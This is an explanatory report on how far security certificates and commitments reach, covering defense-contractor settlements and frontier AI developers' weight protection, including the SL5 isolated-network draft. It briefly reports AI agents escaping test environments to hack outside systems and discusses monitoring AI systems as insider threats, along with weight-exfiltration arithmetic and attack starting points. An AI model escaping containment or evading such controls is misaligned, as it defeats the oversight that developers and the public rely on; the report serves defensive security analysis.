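The clearest case about scope concerned an internal development system at Raytheon, the defense contractor. The government alleged that Raytheon had used the system on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts without the required controls. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million over the allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*.

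According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the companies, a Raytheon division built the network, called "1.0", for unclassified work. The government alleged that from August 2015 to June 2021 the network did not meet NIST SP 800-171, and that Raytheon never wrote a security plan for it. The government also said that in May 2020 Raytheon told some government customers it believed the network did not comply. Raytheon later replaced the network. The companies denied the allegations, including the claim that the security rules applied to 1.0 at all, and admitted no liability.

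A certificate for another Raytheon network could have been accurate throughout those six years, but it would not have helped a customer whose work was on 1.0.

The Georgia Tech case involved a score with an apparently wide scope. The university's research affiliate agreed to pay $875,000, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. In December 2020, the university and the affiliate had reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that no campus-wide IT system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, not any real system that would handle defense information. It also alleged that a lab doing cyber-defense research for the Defense Department had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus software until December 2021. These were allegations, with no finding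 of liability. If they were right, the campus-wide score was less informative than a score for a single lab would have been.

The Justice Department announced at least three more settlements in 2026. In one, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2.04 million over alleged failures between April 2020 and December 2023 on "one of Honeywell's networks", according to the department's press release, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with the company names two networks, the Grey Network and the Gold Network, which may form a single larger one. Either way, a customer who read only the press release would not know which systems the case concerned.

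The largest of the three involved ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which agreed to pay $13 million. Starks (2026) reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that ILC allegedly lacked an up-to-date security plan for each of its covered systems and stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards. The alleged violations ran from 2018 to 2024. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, said it had fixed the problems by that October.

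LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 in a settlement. It had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it −170, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. On the scoring method described above, LOGZONE had failed requirements worth 280 of the 313 available points. A few disputed judgments can't explain a gap that large. The case was more about controls than scope, but it shows that a self-reported score can be very unreliable.

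| Case | Payment | Alleged problem | Who raised it | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | Development network with no security plan | Former director of engineering | Denied |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | $875,000 | Campus-wide score that matched no real system | Two former members of the cybersecurity team | No finding |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Few of the required controls in place | Government assessors | No finding |
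| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | $2.04 million | Noncompliant network or networks | Former employee | No admission |
| ILC, 2026 | $13 million | Missing security plans and unprotected cloud storage | Former director of cybersecurity | No admission |

MORSECORP, which agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025, made some admissions as part of its settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

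### More weight on lawsuits

The law firm Jenner & Block argues in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that the suspension may increase contractors' exposure to these suits, because self-assessment is for now the main form of verification. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) treats the LOGZONE case as a sign of closer scrutiny of self-assessments. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that noncompliance can bring criminal as well as civil penalties. Law firms sell advice on this risk, but their reasoning seems right. If no outside assessor checks the boundary before a contract begins, more depends on what happens when someone later finds that it was wrong.

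The government can still send its own assessors during the pause, as SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) notes. Government assessors caught LOGZONE, but they can visit only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of contractors that hold CUI.

Contractors have doubts about their own scores. In *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, Poireault (2026) reported a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 percent. The suspension cannot explain the fall, because the survey took place in May, two months earlier. Perhaps some companies had looked at their systems more carefully as they prepared for an outside assessment.

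Settlement amounts give a rough idea of how well lawsuits deter a company from drawing a false boundary. Raytheon and Nightwing's settlement was twice the amount labeled as restitution, and Honeywell's was 2.1 times. If restitution roughly equals what a company gains by ignoring the rules, a company that cared only about money would comply if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 50 percent. This estimate leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and damage to the company's reputation, which could easily matter more. Even so, a small contractor might reasonably guess that its chance of getting caught is far below 50 percent.

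Lawsuits also depend heavily on insiders. Whistleblowers started four of the five cases in the table and received 18 to 23 percent of the payments. A machine shop with no security staff may have nobody who understands the boundary well enough to report that it is wrong. The cases are also slow. Honeywell's whistleblower sued in March 2022 and the parties signed the settlement in August 2026, so a customer choosing a supplier in 2023 would have learned nothing from that case.

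A company is liable under the False Claims Act only for what it knew or recklessly ignored. If it honestly forgot an old test account like Microsoft's, a suit would probably fail, even though an intruder could still use the account. Lawsuits are therefore useful against companies that lie about scope, but they are a poor substitute for having someone check it.

### How other certificates state their scope

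Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, a company sets the scope itself. It must consider how its work depends on other organizations and put the scope in writing. The certificate carries a short scope statement, such as "development and support of payroll software at the Leeds office". A customer can see from this that the company's Manchester office is not covered, but not whether the assessor looked at the login service that both offices share.

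An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate also refers to a Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists the security controls it uses and explains why it left out any of the standard's 93 reference controls. The statement does not record which systems were left out, and many companies share it only on request.

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm, although people often call it a certificate. The company's management describes the system, including its infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year.

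A careful reader can learn more from a SOC 2 description than from an ISO scope statement or a CMMC certificate. But the company still chooses which service to describe, and it can "carve out" a supplier, such as its cloud host, so that the auditor does not test the supplier's controls. The report must disclose the carve-out. Companies usually give the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else sees a logo on a website.

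Under FedRAMP, the cloud provider draws an authorization boundary around its service and documents what is inside. An independent assessor tests the system, and a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Agencies can read the detailed documents, and the public can see which services are authorized.

FedRAMP's newer minimum assessment scope, introduced in 2025, requires providers to include anything likely to handle federal customers' data, or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second test is much closer to a dependency-based scope than CMMC's test is, and the radio company's build server would probably meet it. However, people can disagree about what is "likely", and the provider still makes the first judgment.

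| Scheme | What determines the scope | Where a reader can find it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Whether a system can handle CUI or helps to protect systems that do | Security plan, with a broad label in the database | The company and its assessor; defense officials see the label |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's choice, after considering dependencies on others | Short statement on the certificate | Anyone who sees the certificate |
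| SOC 2 | The company's choice of service | Detailed description in the report | Customers, usually in confidence |
| FedRAMP minimum assessment scope | Whether a system is likely to handle or affect federal data | Provider's authorization documents | Federal agencies |

Defenders of limited certificates can argue that a stated scope is honest. No assessor can examine everything, and a company that writes "Leeds office" on its certificate has not misled anyone about its Manchester office. Buyers who care, such as a large bank with its own security team, can read the scope statement, ask for the full report and refuse to sign if the answers are poor.

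Critics reply that most buyers check only whether a supplier is certified. A purchasing form may ask whether the supplier is "ISO 27001 certified" and accept only a yes or no. The employee who fills it in may never open the certificate. A small customer that did read it might still not know to ask about a shared login service, or might lack the bargaining power to get an answer.

Both descriptions are probably accurate for different buyers. The defenders' argument is strongest for SOC 2, where a determined customer can get a real description of the system, and weakest for CMMC, where the certificate doesn't state the scope. Adding a sentence about scope to the CMMC certificate and the database entry would take almost no effort, and would help careful readers without requiring anything of others.

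### Questions to ask about a certificate

A customer does not need a network diagram to ask useful questions:

- Will you do our work on the system that the assessor examined, and only there? Raytheon allegedly used a development network with no security plan on 29 contracts and subcontracts.
- What real machines, people and sites does the score describe? Georgia Tech's 98 allegedly described none that would handle defense information.
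- Who outside the company checked the boundary and the controls? LOGZONE's own score was 280 points higher than the government's.
- Which systems outside the boundary can change something inside it, and why did you leave them out? CMMC does not require a written answer, so the customer may have to ask for one.
- Which suppliers hold our data or run part of the system, and did anyone assess them? The ILC case involved an outside cloud company, and a SOC 2 auditor may not have tested a supplier's controls.

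## What certificates and security commitments cover at frontier AI developers

A customer asking a frontier developer those questions would first need some idea of which systems the company runs. Developers are unlikely to publish a complete list, because it would help intruders. The nearest public substitute is an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page. It describes security controls the company intended to have in place before releasing more dangerous models, and most of the controls apply to a particular place where an intruder could start.

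### Where the weights and secrets are

Besides the weights, an intruder might want research secrets, such as training methods, or the credentials that open the systems holding either. Other documents fill in places that Anthropic's plan leaves out:

- Training clusters produce the weights and save copies along the way. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, note that outside evaluators typically test an unreleased model on these intermediate copies.
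- Cloud partners run finished models for customers. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, including an Amazon region for Secret data.
- Some models never leave the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' security, lists versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. An intruder might prefer one of these to the public version.
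- Research tools give staff a way to work on models. Anthropic planned tools that give researchers no direct access to the weights, and it treats training techniques and settings as sensitive too.
- Laptops hold logins. The same plan would let them run only approved software and restrict their access if they fell behind on critical updates.
- Code and build systems take in software from outside. Anthropic planned to scan every incoming package and to require a record of where it came from.
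- Chat and documents contain research secrets in plain language, which is what an intruder found at OpenAI in 2023.
- Test environments hold models whose behavior nobody yet knows well. Evaluators may need access to the model's internals, the test data or the computers underneath, according to Hurel and colleagues.
- AI agents write code and use internal tools. Anthropic devoted parts of a February 2026 report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model to monitoring the use of its coding agent inside the company and the code changes that staff and agents submit.
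- Data suppliers employ people who rate a model's answers. Roughly 50,000 such people used Anthropic's models through its feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Offices belong on the list as well, since Anthropic planned regular sweeps for listening devices.

The radio company in the earlier example could keep its Army specifications on three servers. A frontier developer needs copies of its weights in several of these places at once, and an intruder could steal the weights from any of them. The dependency procedure would also add the build systems, many of the laptops and any AI agent that can change code on a training cluster. It would still leave out the chat system if nobody had posted a password there, because chat doesn't control any other system. The procedure would then include chat only if the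 company counted research secrets among the things to protect.

### Certificates for things that customers buy

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of eight enterprise products are in scope for three audit programs: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, a related privacy standard. Six are in scope for all three, including the coding assistant Codex and the API that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The list includes no training cluster or research system.

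The certificate may cover fewer products than the list does. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI may regard its products for teachers and hospitals as versions of those services, but a customer buying one of them would have to ask whether the certificate includes it. The latest SOC 2 report covers the year to June 30, 2026.

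Product certificates probably cover some copies of the model weights. OpenAI says in *Security & privacy* that an outside auditor evaluated the infrastructure behind the API and its business products, and servers have to load the weights to answer requests. But the auditor was checking controls that matter to customers, who mainly worry about their own data. The weights also exist where OpenAI trained them, so a clean report on the product infrastructure gives only weak assurance against their theft.

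OpenAI's broadest scope statement concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. The company says its management system under that standard covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as producer and provider. Producing a model presumably includes training it, so the statement might extend to research, unlike anything else in OpenAI's public material. But the standard is not mainly a test of defenses, and it "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

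Anthropic lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 on a help page about its commercial products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude's enterprise service and API inside a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", meaning the systems that serve customers. The SOC 2 report therefore probably covers that environment and not research. The public entry for ISO/IEC 42001 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date but no list of systems.

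Anthropic also has FedRAMP High authorization for Claude for Government, a separate application. Since July 2026 it has offered test versions of its coding and office agents in that application, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). The models themselves have no authorization because FedRAMP certifies services, and Anthropic describes the models as "software components, not cloud services". A model that runs in Amazon's government cloud relies on Amazon's authorization.

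Anthropic says its ordinary Claude Enterprise product may also hold controlled unclassified information, based on an outside firm's letter about NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3. The letter may not satisfy CMMC, which uses Revision 2 and has its own FedRAMP requirement for cloud providers, so a defense contractor would be safer using Claude for Government.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. The authorization used the newer minimum assessment scope, which covers what is likely to affect federal data. Training systems arguably belong in that scope, because someone who tampered with a model during training could change the answers an agency later receives. The public can't see how OpenAI drew the scope, though federal agencies can.

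Google's certificates cover the most services. Google Cloud (2026) lists well over 100, including its platform for selling AI models, the Gemini app, Gmail and Docs. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Google Achieves FedRAMP High Authorization for Vertex AI Search, Generative AI*, Google also has FedRAMP High authorization for Gemini in its office software and for generative AI on its Vertex cloud platform. None of the services Google Cloud lists is a system for training Google's own models. Google's researchers presumably use Gmail and Docs, but the certificates cover these services as Google sells them.

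A certificate that covers many sites can still leave out research. In an older Google certificate, the certifying firm EY CertifyPoint (2024) listed more than 100 data centers and more than 100 offices, but stated that the scope was "limited to Enterprise Customers" and to selected production infrastructure. A training cluster in one of those buildings could therefore have been uncertified even if the servers next to it were covered. That certificate expired in May 2024, and its successor may use different wording.

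| Developer | Covered by name | Closest approach to training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products, Claude for Government | ISO/IEC 42001, with no public list of systems |
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT business products, Codex, two government products | ISO/IEC 42001, for "products and models" |
| Google | Cloud and office services, Gemini app | Shared data centers and offices, for enterprise customers only |

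Certifying products this way is reasonable, because a bank that sends documents to a chatbot wants to know what happens to them. A regulator or journalist would be wrong to take the same SOC 2 report as evidence that nobody can steal the model.

### Promises about thieves

Developers address theft more directly in their safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures to secure model weights in all of them except that of Naver, a South Korean company. These policies are the companies' own promises, and a promise to prevent theft means little unless the company specifies which kinds of attackers it covers.

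Anthropic has changed its security commitment several times. In May 2025 it applied protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to its Claude Opus 4 model, partly to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The same month it amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which defined the ASL-3 standard, and narrowed the list of attackers the standard was meant to stop. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the amended wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence.

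Anthropic gave two reasons. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) was more likely to lead to that than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they did not much affect the risk. The first reason is sensible for that danger. The second is weaker, since a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of those employees, but Anthropic was not claiming to stop foreign intelligence services at this level.

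The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans include maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. The main text does not repeat the 2025 exclusion, but the exclusion probably still applies to the minimum level of protection, which is ASL-3.

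Anthropic's more demanding security goals are in its recommendations. For models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Once AI can automate research, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

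Anthropic's plan for that stage covers development, which its product certificates don't. The company intends to log all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search the logs for threats, including those from employees and from the AI systems themselves. It also promises to complete unconventional security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026, according to its policy page. The detailed goals are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as public goals, not "hard commitments".

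Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Under the current version, it commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

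OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. When a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, OpenAI requires security controls as it develops the model, and further safeguards before release. At "Critical", it requires the safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI for addressing internal models at all, but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. Some internal models may also never be tested against the thresholds, such as a modified copy that a small team uses for safety research. This criticism seems fair, because nobody has decided how much protection an untested model needs, which was also true of Microsoft's forgotten test account.

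Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is similar. According to METR, version 3.0 defines capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. It expresses the recommended security on RAND's scale. None of the three policies gives outsiders the equivalent of a network diagram. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, one author estimates from public documents that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal gangs but not a capable state.

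### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is unusually specific about where weights are stored. Its security chapter requires signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. Such a registry would settle much of the scope question for weights, but it would omit a laptop or build server that can reach the weights without storing them. Signatories must also state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. It is unclear how this fits with Anthropic's exclusion, and the answer may depend on how skilled an insider the company has to plan for.

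California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. This includes research copies, which product certificates mostly do not cover. But the company chooses the measures, and it must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It might therefore never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign state.

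The US defense budget law for fiscal 2026 could raise these questions again in contractor rules. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The law's definition of that AI includes the weights, the source code, and the methods and data behind the model. The department must build on existing programs such as CMMC and write the framework into its contracts. If the framework's scope followed the legal definition, it would extend well beyond the product and into research.

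The department was required to give Congress a status report by mid-June 2026, and four weeks after that deadline it suspended Phase II of CMMC. The framework therefore depends partly on a contractor program whose replacement is undecided. The suspension also removed the outside assessors who might have checked an AI company's boundary.

### Where incidents began

An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in July 2024 that the intruder took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. According to that report, the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The separation between the messaging system and the model systems apparently held, as it did between Cloudflare's wiki and its global network, but it did not protect the research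 secrets that employees had discussed in the forum.

Two later intrusions began at suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an intruder had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analyzed how people used OpenAI's API website. The intruder copied names, email addresses and similar details of API users. OpenAI said the intruder had obtained no chats, passwords or API keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The SOC 2 report for that month includes the API in its scope. The report and the breach notice can both be accurate, because the intruder took the details from a supplier's systems, which OpenAI did not run.

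In the other case, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group of users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access. This happened on the day Anthropic began offering the model, which it limited to certain organizations because of the model's hacking ability. The essay describes use of the model and doesn't mention stolen weights. That distinction matters less than it would for an ordinary product, because someone who wants a model's help with an attack can get it without the weights, at least until the company notices and cuts off access.

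Anthropic has also exposed information without an intrusion. In March 2026, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, became public by mistake. Neither leak is known to have included model weights. Publishing systems are easy to leave out of a security boundary because everything in them is supposed to become public eventually.

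The data suppliers' case was an exposure with no known break-in. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Workers on those platforms generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled kind of attacker it worries about. The workers could talk to the models but, as far as is known, could not copy them. An assessor who looked only at Anthropic's commercial products, where the filters did run, could have missed the platforms.

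In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked into systems belonging to others. Most of the security rules discussed so far are meant to keep intruders away from something valuable inside the boundary. To catch this risk, an assessor would have had to check which outside systems the test environment could reach. A firewall that blocks incoming connections may still allow outgoing ones, and agents often need the internet to do their work.

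By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Act, like the product certificates, would cover a model that a company sells but not the same model in a test.

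### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside the companies, where they could catch problems that an assessment of a declared system would miss. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

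OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A SOC 2 auditor starts from management's description of a system, but an embedded outside evaluator with an employee's access can start from what staff say. If a researcher mentioned in a chat channel that an old copy of a model was still on a test cluster, the evaluator could ask who can log in to it, even if the cluster was on nobody's list. Several of the failures described earlier, including Microsoft's old test account and Cloudflare's four leftover credentials, involved things the company had forgotten or misunderstood. An outsider who is free to look around has some chance of finding such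 things.

That chance shouldn't be overstated, because none of the four groups is mainly an auditor of computer networks. According to Hurel and colleagues, METR mostly measures what models can do, and Apollo Research studies whether they pursue hidden goals. Six people could also spend all their time on questions about the models' behavior and never look at the build system. The agreed scopes at OpenAI raise the same boundary problem as a certificate, since a group that may examine only one kind of risk is also limited in what it can check, and OpenAI helped set those limits.

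Earlier outside reviews had similar limits. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes some of the company's security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network. METR reviewed a different part of the report, on AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is clearer than most certificates about what it omits. It states that the report and the review apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither covers Mythos Preview.

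Anthropic's risk reports have since had to cover more than its certificates do. They must include all its publicly available models, and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Its August 2026 report discussed "Model 2", an internal model it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A certificate for commercial products would not need to mention such a model. Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

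Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. A trust that elects much of Anthropic's board can ask for a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, so it is possible that no outsider reads the whole report.

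Evaluators also add to the systems that need protection. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the security risks of outside access, including stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. The proposed safeguards follow old principles, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Those principles are hard to reconcile with access as broad as an employee's. The more widely an evaluator can search for forgotten systems, the more an intruder gains by stealing that evaluator's login, so a security assessment ought to cover the evaluators' own laptops and accounts.

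## Putting model weights in an isolated network

A login stolen from an evaluator would be much less useful if it worked only from inside a guarded building, which is one reason to put a developer's most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer might do this. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose technical participants include security engineers from frontier developers.

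The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. The March 2026 draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and specialized chips, and leaves many other controls for later. The draft was still at version 0.1 after an update on June 4, according to the web edition's *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026).

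### RAND's levels and the attacker behind SL5

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority ones. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

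Developers appear to be a long way from SL5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarized a Financial Times report of December 4 in which people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterized the assessments, and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of unknown software flaws, out of scope for its current safeguards, so even by its own account it is well short of SL5.

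The SL5 draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public, work for years with up to $1 billion, and can use access their state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer to get more value from using its models for research than from selling access to them, which greatly affects whether isolation is practical.

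### A small enclave inside a larger one

The outer boundary surrounds what the draft calls the SL5 Network, where the developer trains, studies and uses its protected models. Nothing on this network may connect to an outside network. The SL5 Network can cover several sites, such as distant data centers and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product should not expose the traffic.

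Every machine on the network has to be in a specially built area, modeled on the rooms where US agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence. The walls block radio signals, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff may not have wireless devices, cameras or microphones inside, or make video calls there. They enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

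The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves. Training and all other work that needs direct access to the weights happen there, including running the model and examining its internals. An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Researchers therefore have to write code elsewhere and get it through testing before sending it in, rather than trying it out inside the enclave.

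Each weight enclave must fit in a single facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection to each other. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large to send at that speed has to travel on encrypted drives.

A lot of research would take place between the two boundaries. Lower-risk models can run there. Experiments designed by a protected model can also run there, on confined machines and with code that humans have not fully reviewed. The protected model could also write only a general plan for less capable models outside the weight enclave to carry out.

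The design combines the two positions on where to draw a boundary. The weight enclave is small, as supporters of enclaves want, and contains so little software that people have some chance of checking it all. The wider network includes the research systems that supply the enclave's code, which satisfies supporters of a dependency-based scope. Under a similar design, the radio company would have put its build server and programmers inside an outer boundary and the Army's specifications inside a stricter inner one.

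The draft's staffing rules fit this design less well. The highest of its five vetting levels is for people with custody of the weights, and only they may enter the specially built areas without an escort. But researchers have to be in those areas to use even the wider network. Read literally, the draft would require researchers who never touch the weights to be vetted as custodians or escorted constantly. A later version will probably have to relax this.

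### What a bandwidth cap can stop

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest part of the draft to analyze. If the weights take up W bytes and the connection carries r bits a second, copying them out takes 8W/r seconds, because a byte is eight bits.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, an intruder could copy them in about 27 minutes, perhaps before anyone had read the alert. If the connection were capped at 10 megabits a second, copying them would take about 18.5 days, even using the whole connection. An intruder who used only one percent of the capped capacity, to hide among ordinary traffic, would need about five years. The main advantage of the cap is that it works even if nobody detects the intruder.

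A developer should do the calculation for the smallest copy worth stealing, though. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, an intruder might round it to 4 bits and accept a somewhat worse model, which would cut the 18.5 days to under five.

A stricter cap makes theft take longer but also limits how much the models can send out. At about half a megabit a second, stealing the full 2 terabytes would take a year. Models write in tokens, short pieces of text that average roughly four characters, or 32 bits, so this cap would allow about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 AI agents that each produce 100. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, the same connection could then serve 1,600 agents.

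Research secrets are a different problem because they are so small. A 1-megabyte file of research code could be sent out in under a second at 10 megabits a second, and in 16 seconds at half a megabit a second. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code. No cap that lets useful results out could stop a file that small.

The cap therefore protects weights but not ideas. An intruder who stole a file would still have to get it out of the wider isolated network, but an employee could remember its contents. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some insights can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The report proposes a separate scale of five security levels for such insights. Protecting ideas depends much more on the outer boundary and on the people inside it.

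### The two scoping rules at a frontier developer

CMMC does not cover model weights as such, but its test can be applied by treating them as CUI. The table compares the resulting scope with a dependency-based one, which keeps adding anything that can change a system already included. Both scopes are for a developer that wants to protect only the weights.

| System | CMMC rule | Dependency-based scope | SL5 draft |
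|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | In, for all requirements | In from the start | Weight enclave |
| Cloud partner's servers that run the model for customers | Provider needs FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent | In, with the systems that manage them | Not allowed for a protected model |
| Login service for the cluster | In, for the relevant requirements | In | Inside the isolated network |
| Build system for training code | Out if staff carry the code across by hand; arguable over a network | In, because it supplies code | Wider network, with testing and signing before code enters the enclave |
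| Researchers' laptops | Out if they only display a restricted virtual desktop | In | Replaced by wired machines in the guarded areas |
| AI agent that edits training code | Servers running its model in, if they hold protected weights; its workspace may be out | In | Protected model in the enclave, its experiments outside |
| Platform where people rate answers | Out if it cannot receive the weights | In, because the ratings change the model | Outside, with screening of the data |
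| Public web pages used in training | Out | In, if taken literally | Outside, with screening of the data |
| Office chat about research | Out | Out, unless someone posts a password | Inside, if it contains protected research |

The CMMC rule would produce a fairly small scope here and leave out some of the most useful places for an intruder to start. Someone who took over the build system could add code that copies the weights or quietly damages the model during training. The agent's workspace is also a useful starting place because, although it may never hold a copy of the weights, its output ends up running next to them.

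A dependency-based scope includes these systems but is hard to limit. Training data changes the weights, so a strict reading would include every website the developer collects text from, and no assessor could examine them all. The developer has to cut the dependency somewhere, and the draft's method is to hold outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the screening flags.

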